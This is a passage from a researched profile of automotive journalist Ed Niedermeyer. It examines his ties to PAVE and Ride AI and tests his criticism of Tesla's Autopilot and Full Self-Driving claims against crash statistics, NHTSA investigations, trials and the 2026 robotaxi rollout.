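One of his early pieces there was about Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), the coalition that later employed him. PAVE had launched on 7 January 2019 at CES, the technology fair in Las Vegas. Toyota (2019) described it as an alliance of companies, non-profits and universities that would inform the public about driver assistance and self-driving vehicles. It planned public events, workshops for officials and training materials for car salespeople. Its first co-chairs came from the National Safety Council and Audi. In October 2021 it added board members from the self-driving truck developer Plus,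 the robotaxi developer Motional, the sensor maker Luminar and the car dealers' association (PAVE 2021). It is harder to establish who funds PAVE than who belongs to it, but companies with a commercial stake in the technology clearly help to govern it. Tesla was not a member at launch, according to CleanTechnica's *Afraid Of Driverless Technology?* (2019).

In a friendly but critical article, *How PAVE Can Make A Difference in Autonomous Car Education*, Niedermeyer (2019) agreed with Jack Stilgoe, an academic who had warned PAVE not to treat public doubt as ignorance. Stilgoe wrote that scientists had made that mistake with genetically modified crops, when people had legitimate questions that nobody was listening to. Niedermeyer himself worried that a broad coalition would be too slow and too polite to correct dangerous statements, and he said so at a PAVE breakfast for journalists.

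He tested this the next morning. Tesla's salespeople were reportedly telling customers that the "legal aspect" of Full Self-Driving was far from settled, and Musk tweeted that a feature that would let a car follow its owner was meeting "some regulatory pushback". Niedermeyer knew that the federal government had no approval process for such software. He asked PAVE for a short statement of the rules, which did not have to mention Tesla, but a week later he had not received one. A friend who worked for one of PAVE's member organisations, Amitai Bin-Nun, gave him a statement instead. Bin-Nun confirmed that federal rules did not prevent the sale or use of self-driving cars with conventional controls, though some states had their own requirements. Niedermeyer concluded that it was "absurd" to think regulators could delay Tesla's software in the United States. That went further than Bin-Nun's statement,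 because some states, including California, require a permit for driverless cars.

PAVE's co-chairs, Nantel and Stertz, replied on the same site in *PAVE Explains Its Mission To Demystify Autonomous Vehicles*. They wrote that PAVE would not lobby and was not a public relations exercise. They called PAVE "unapologetically enthusiastic" about the technology, but admitted that the industry had sometimes confused consumers with claims that hadn't held up. They didn't explain why PAVE had failed to answer Niedermeyer's question.

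He ended his article by promising to do everything he could to help PAVE, and sometime after October 2019 he went to work for it. The exact dates are unclear. FreightWaves' page gives his PAVE title and has a photograph time-stamped October 2021, and his publisher's current biography no longer mentions the job. FAV Summit's *Ed Niedermeyer*, written when PAVE had more than 60 members, describes his reporting in the past tense, although he was still co-hosting The Autonocast.

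The public record shows little about his daily work at PAVE. The group's message in those years was close to his own. In a November article in Fortune, Andringa (2021), PAVE's executive director, argued that the way people talk about driving automation can cost lives, and compared educating them to the campaigns for seat belts and against drunk driving. Niedermeyer had been saying much the same about the term "Full Self-Driving", though that doesn't mean he wrote PAVE's material.

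### Ride AI and the film *Musk*

By 2024 Niedermeyer was also hosting the Ride AI podcast for Micromobility Industries, an events company. In October that year he and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, discussed Tesla's unveiling of the Cybercab, its planned robotaxi. The two then put together the programme for the first Ride AI Summit, held in Hollywood on 2 April 2025. Speakers came from Waymo, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox and several other developers, and guests could travel there in a driverless Waymo. Ride AI sold tickets only to a small group of chief executives and other leaders. On stage, Niedermeyer interviewed Vishay Nihalani, a director of product management at Waymo, about how the company deploys its robotaxis. His publisher's biography still lists him as the summit's program director, but by 2026 the podcast's listing credited Sophia Tung and James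 Gross as its creators.

His most recent project outside journalism is *Musk*, an almost four-hour documentary by Alex Gibney, who has made many films about powerful people and institutions. Niedermeyer appears in it and is also a consulting producer, according to Micromobility's *Ed Niedermeyer*. Consulting producers usually advise on a film's subject, but how much he shaped this one is unknown. Roy and Korosec recorded an episode without him while he was in Venice for the festival where the film premiered.

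Screen Daily's *Gibney’s exhaustive documentary plays Venice ahead of berths in Toronto and London* (2026) found that the film made a persuasive case that Musk had become more dangerous as his influence grew, but was too slick in places. The reviewer expected it to appeal mostly to progressives and doubted that well-informed viewers would learn much. Musk refused to be interviewed, so Gibney used old footage and an AI simulation of him. In September, a month before the planned American release, Musk's lawyer threatened to sue for defamation. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk threatens to sue over Gibney documentary's "space lasers" claim* (2026) reported that the lawyer's letter focused on an interview with Ashley St. Clair, a former partner of Musk's, about messages Musk had sent before the 2024 election, which are not closely related to Niedermeyer's subject.

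### How independent is he?

Companies that develop driverless cars have an interest in separating themselves from Tesla, because a fatal Autopilot crash hurts Waymo and Motional if people blame self-driving cars in general, but hurts only their competitor if people blame Tesla. Niedermeyer worked for a coalition of such companies and later ran a conference for their executives, which may have given him a reason to distinguish too sharply between Tesla and those companies. No prominent critic seems to have pressed this point against him by name, and Tesla's insinuation in 2016 was about short selling, a separate matter. The question is still fair, especially as Nantel and Stertz acknowledged that some people suspected PAVE of being a marketing tool.

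The best evidence for the suspicion is an article he wrote before he joined, much of which could have been written by a communications adviser to Waymo. In October 2019 the Washington Post reported that some Silicon Valley residents objected to being guinea pigs for the self-driving cars on their streets. In *Silicon Valley’s Anti-Autonomy Backlash Is Afraid Of The Wrong Things*, Niedermeyer (2019) replied that the real danger was the Teslas that nobody noticed, while Waymo's test vehicles reflected "a reassuring culture of cautious safety". He reported that people in the industry feared Musk would bring all of them into disrepute, and he urged them to be "a lot more aggressive about naming and shaming".

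But the date also counts in his favour, because he held this view before PAVE employed him. He had been criticising Tesla since at least 2014, so the job can't have caused it. More likely, the view helped him get the job. The article also shows that he doesn't oppose automation as such, since an opponent would have sided with the residents. Niedermeyer saw his own role similarly. He had told PAVE's founders that their coalition could do "so much necessary good" if it was willing to correct misinformation, including from companies.

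His record on the developers he prefers is mixed. In the same article he condemned the attitude at Uber that had led to the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, but he also listed Uber's self-driving unit, along with Waymo, Cruise and several others, as part of a cautious consensus from which Tesla was the "dramatic outlier". General Motors' Cruise turned out not to belong on that list. In October 2023 California took its cars off the road after learning that the company had hidden details of a crash involving a pedestrian. The Autonocast's hosts covered the scandal in several episodes, discussed the chief executive's resignation, and reviewed what went wrong when GM closed the business in December 2024. They have also discussed Waymo's recalls, its use of remote assistants overseas, and a Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica. Niedermeyer was right to distinguish among developers,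 but in 2019 he trusted a whole group of companies when at most some of them had earned it.

He has been fairly open about his connections. His speaker biographies gave his PAVE title, his publisher lists his roles at Ride AI and on the film, and in the 2019 article on PAVE he told readers that he knew people inside the coalition and that Bin-Nun was a friend. The podcast also has commercial ties. On air, its hosts thank the sponsors of their annual CES party, and by 2024 Roy was a principal at a firm that advises companies in AI, robotics and transport, according to The Truth About Cars' *#EditorialPodcasts*. Listeners can take these ties into account, but could do so better if they knew how much money was involved and which companies it came from.

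These ties matter more when he discusses Waymo than when he discusses Tesla. His complaints about Tesla are mostly about things outsiders can check, such as missed deadlines, product names and crash reports. Readers depend much more on his judgement when he describes the safety culture inside Waymo, and he has relied on the company and its peers for guests and speakers.

The difficulty with Tesla is that Niedermeyer has openly taken a side. In early 2025, during protests outside Tesla showrooms across the United States, an Autonocast summary included a joke that he had stopped "protesting Tesla for long enough" to help Roy find an electric bike. This suggests that he joined the protests. If he did, he was by then campaigning against the company as well as reporting on it.

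## His case against Tesla's self-driving claims, and the answers to it

Niedermeyer makes his case against Tesla at greatest length in *Elon Take the Wheel*, subtitled *The Danger and Delusion of Tesla's Self-Driving Technology*. This is probably the book announced in 2025 as *The Autopilot Effect*, though that title doesn't appear on the publisher's page. The publisher, BenBella Books, says he drew on nearly a decade of research and on interviews with Tesla insiders and automation experts.

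The first responses came mostly from people who already disliked Musk. Cooper recommended the book to "new and longtime Elon haters alike" when introducing a podcast interview on publication day (*Elon Musk's Self-Driving Dead End*, 2026). Two days later Niedermeyer appeared on Tech Won't Save Us, another podcast critical of the technology industry (*Elon Musk's Autopilot Put Profit Before Safety*, 2026). *Elon Take the Wheel*, in the trade magazine Kirkus Reviews, has the milder tagline "Driving automation's rocky road".

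### What he argues

Niedermeyer starts from automation complacency, the decline in people's attention when they supervise a machine that usually works. He told Current Affairs in 2022 that watching Autopilot is a different task from driving, and that people are worse at it. Because the machine rarely fails, the supervisor's mind wanders. When it does fail, that person has to work out what is happening and take control almost at once. He said "There's no moral or skill factor in this," so good drivers are affected too.

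By his account, Google learned this in 2012, when it tested a similar product called AutoPilot and found people eating, doing their makeup and using laptops at the wheel. Google dropped the product and kept working towards a car that needed no supervisor. Tesla launched its own Autopilot three years later. Niedermeyer also considers the name "Full Self-Driving" a hazard in itself. He described an experiment in which researchers gave two groups of drivers the same system, calling it "autonodrive" for one group and driver assistance for the other. The "autonodrive" group used it less safely.

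Niedermeyer complains that Tesla designed Autopilot for highways but let drivers turn it on anywhere, and that Musk rejected a camera to watch the driver because of the cost. He cites the Wall Street Journal's reporting for the second claim.

His objection to Full Self-Driving is more fundamental. Tesla promised a car that would drive itself anywhere a human could, using cameras. Most other developers aim for driverless cars that stay within a mapped area, and they add laser and radar sensors. Niedermeyer called Tesla's version "an absolute fantasy". He said the software makes "probabilistic inference", meaning it works out what is probably on the road ahead, and that a wrong guess can kill someone. He granted that other companies' software does this too, but said they use it within a larger system and a limited area, where they can be much more certain of the result. He also pointed to Tesla's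 2016 promotional video, in which the company said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. By his figures, Tesla drove about 500 miles to film it, and staff had to take over roughly every three miles.

Niedermeyer sees the advance sale of Full Self-Driving as the most serious example of the funding treadmill he described in *Ludicrous*. In the new book, he blames regulators, financial markets and the media for failing to catch it.

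### Tesla's defence

Tesla mainly answers that it tells drivers to supervise. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), which closed the agency's first Autopilot investigation, describes how Tesla did this. Drivers had to accept an agreement before they first used Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, and a message told them to keep their hands on the wheel each time they switched it on. If the car didn't detect their hands, it showed a warning, sounded a chime 15 seconds later and a louder one 10 seconds after that, and then slowed down. From September 2016, drivers who ignored the warnings lost Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Tesla has since added "Supervised" to the name of Full Self-Driving.

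Tesla also argues that drivers understand they are responsible for operating the car safely. Its *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* quotes the driver in a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, who testified that he was "highly aware" that he still had this responsibility. Tesla publishes crash rates that favour its systems, and says that the video it collects from customers' cars helps it improve the software. It also now runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, which is the hardest answer for Niedermeyer to dismiss.

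### The 40% figure

The dispute over one of these crash rates shows how hard they are to check. Joshua Brown was killed in the Florida crash of May 2016 when his Model S, on Autopilot, hit a lorry crossing the highway. When NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017, it reported that Tesla's crash rate had "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". Musk tweeted the sentence that day, and Bloomberg declared Autopilot "vindicated" in a headline.

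Tesla released Autosteer as a software update in October 2015, so many cars had driven both with and without it. NHTSA divided the number of crashes that set off an airbag by the miles driven. Before Autosteer there were 86 crashes in 64.8 million miles, or 1.33 per million. Afterwards there were 192 in 235.9 million, or 0.81 per million, a fall of 39%.

Randy Whitfield of Quality Control Systems, a statistics firm in Maryland, asked for the data in February 2017. NHTSA had not answered by late June, so he sued. In July the agency told him it had refused the request because releasing the data could harm Tesla's competitive position. The government released the data in November 2018, 641 days after the request. Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) traced the problem to the mileage figures. NHTSA had asked for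 each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed, but Tesla apparently supplied the last reading before installation and the first one after it. For most cars at least one reading was missing, or the two didn't match.

| Mileage data available | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before (millions) | Crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
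| Two readings with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

NHTSA counted the missing miles as zero. For the 14,260 cars with only a later mileage reading, it counted 15 crashes before Autosteer but no miles, which made driving without Autosteer look more dangerous than it was. The cars with a gap between readings covered about 58 million miles in that gap. If all of those miles came after Autosteer, these cars' crash rate fell by about 77%, but if they all came before, it rose by about 60%.

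Only the 5,714 cars with an exact reading allow a clean calculation, and their crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. But this doesn't show that Autosteer causes crashes, because the result rests on 96 crashes in 13% of the cars, which weren't chosen at random. Cars wrecked before October 2015 never got Autosteer and so dropped out of the data, which makes the earlier period look safer than it was. Quality Control Systems Corp. also found that cars with more miles were less likely to have crashed, which is odd enough to suggest that even these data were poor.

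NHTSA's calculation had other problems. It counted every mile after installation, whether or not Autosteer was on. Niedermeyer pointed out on Daily Kanban in 2017 that Tesla had also introduced automatic emergency braking in March 2015. This could have prevented some of the crashes that Autosteer was credited with preventing. The best independent evidence at the time came from the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurers' research body. It found 13% fewer collision claims for cars with Autopilot enabled, but no significant change in injury claims.

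Niedermeyer (2019), in *NHTSA’s Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked*, was the first to report the reanalysis. He explained the missing miles and warned that the small sample was hardly definitive. He was right that the reanalysis had discredited the 40% claim, but he also wondered, without offering evidence, whether NHTSA staff had "colluded with Tesla". Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted in Stanford CIS's *NHTSA's Autopilot Claim That Tesla Touted Disputed in New Study*, gave the likelier explanation that an overworked agency did "a back of the envelope calculation" that became more important than anyone intended. NHTSA had been calling the assessment "cursory" since May 2018.

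Tesla told Jalopnik that Whitfield's firm had "dismissed" the data from all but 5,714 cars. In Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit*, Whitfield replied that the report accounted for every car, which it does. Tesla cited newer figures of its own, but didn't defend how NHTSA had handled the missing miles.

### Does supervision work?

NHTSA's 2017 report held Brown responsible for his crash. The lorry should have been visible for at least seven seconds, and Brown didn't brake or steer. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can't order recalls, reached a different conclusion about the same crash. As Niedermeyer reported, it found that Autopilot didn't monitor the driver's attention well enough and had no firm limits on where it would operate. NHTSA had also noticed that the system worked on any type of road, but it left drivers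 to decide where to use it.

NHTSA later came closer to the safety board's view. In June 2022 it expanded a new investigation to examine whether Autopilot was "undermining the effectiveness of the driver's supervision". Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings. By the time NHTSA closed the case in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. This finding is the strongest official support for Niedermeyer's argument, and it came from the agency that had once cleared Autopilot. But a count of crashes can't show how often supervision fails. MIT researchers reported in 2019 that a group of Autopilot users had stayed alert enough to catch problems, although The Drive said the finding came with "massive caveats".

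Tesla won two trials over Autopilot crashes in California in 2023, but lost one in Miami in August 2025 over the crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The driver, whose testimony Tesla quoted, had been reaching for a dropped phone when the car ran through a junction. The federal jury heard that he knew he was responsible, but still assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to him. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Niedermeyer had made much the same point about responsibility, arguing that people can know they are supposed to pay attention and still stop doing it.

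### Do Tesla's crash figures compare like with like?

Tesla's claims have grown since 2017. Its chief financial officer reportedly said that a car on Full Self-Driving was "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and Musk showed a chart that read "85% less crashes". Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA asking it to examine these figures (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Their letter relied largely on a Reuters investigation.

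They wrote that Tesla had counted its own crashes only when an airbag went off, but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a car was towed away, which include many milder ones. Tesla could have used federal airbag figures instead. It also compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features. It attributed a crash to Full Self-Driving only if the system had been on within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Its count depends on cars sending data automatically, which a badly wrecked car may be unable to do.

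All of these choices favour Tesla, and the comparison of airbag crashes with towed cars is especially hard to defend. The senators also noted that a California judge had ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot was deceptive. But none of this shows that Full Self-Driving is more dangerous than ordinary driving, and it may well be somewhat safer when an attentive person supervises it. Outsiders can't work out by how much, because NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars drive.

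Even a fair comparison wouldn't show how safe robotaxis would be with nobody there to take over. The figures for customers' cars measure the software and a human driver together, so every crash that an alert driver prevents improves Full Self-Driving's record.

### Can Tesla's approach reach driverless operation?

Tesla has run robotaxis without an employee in the car on a small scale. It began with some of its Austin cars in January 2026, and by August the whole Austin fleet appeared to be operating that way (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Tesla's total unsupervised mileage rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

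Tesla's robotaxi fleet grew quickly that autumn. In mid-November Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles registered in Texas and Waymo had 1,321, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Just over half of Tesla's were Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals, and the rest were Model Ys. Since 11 November the Model Ys in Dallas have run around the clock with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of the month Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, but riders had spotted only 518 (Hale, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, 2026). A registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers, and as of mid-November the public could ride in a Cybercab only in Austin.

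The service has limits. *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) describes a ride that took an hour longer than it should have because the Cybercab couldn't use highways. NHTSA is also investigating whether the car meets federal safety standards. Zoox went through the agency's exemption process before launching its paid service, but Tesla did not. In *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026), Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, called this "gobsmacking" and took the inquiry as a sign that the agency was "super frustrated with Tesla". The inquiry concerns the car's design, so it reveals little about how well the software drives.

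The crash record is harder to judge. In June the senators complained that Tesla was the only company that routinely withheld details of crashes involving Full Self-Driving. The mileage is also still small. Americans have a fatal crash roughly once every 80 million miles, so a few million miles without one would prove very little.

Waymo has much more evidence than Tesla. In September 2026 it was about 200 million driverless miles ahead, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. Waymo has also published analyses that show far fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The company did these analyses itself, but they cover driving with no human in the driver's seat to take over. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week.

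Waymo has had serious failures too. On 11 November California barred its cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. It has also issued several software recalls. Waymo has the best record of any developer and uses the extra sensors and maps that Niedermeyer favours, but it still struggles with situations that most human drivers would understand.

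### His predictions

Niedermeyer has been right about Tesla's promises to its customers. In 2022 he mocked the idea that owners just needed to give Full Self-Driving another five years. Nearly five years later, their cars still need supervision. On an October 2026 investor call, Tesla said unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars in the "middle of next year" (Dow, 2026, *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*). Dow noted that Tesla's usual answer for a decade had been the end of next year.

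His warning about complacency has also held up. He told Current Affairs that Full Self-Driving hadn't caused a crash only because it was "so incredibly janky" that nobody could trust it, which implied that drivers would become dangerously inattentive as the software improved. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into the system after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. Those crashes ended the clean record he had described, though they can't show that complacency was the cause.

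Niedermeyer was too confident that Tesla's technical approach couldn't work. He called it "absurd" to expect a camera-only car to drive itself everywhere, but cars that rely on cameras now carry passengers in Texas with nobody supervising from the driver's seat. He can fairly reply that they don't drive everywhere. Tesla got this far by keeping its robotaxis within limited areas, as he had said serious developers do. But he also objected to the cameras, which have turned out to be good enough for a small commercial service. Cooper's summary of the new book, that it shows Musk's approach was "impossible" from the start, is too strong as of late 2026.

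Niedermeyer also feared Tesla would destroy public trust in automated driving before anyone could enjoy its benefits. Waymo's growth suggests that many passengers can distinguish it from Tesla, or don't care. He also said Tesla's business would "completely fall apart" if it lost Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. That prediction hasn't been tested, because Tesla carried out the 2023 recall with a software update and customers kept both features.
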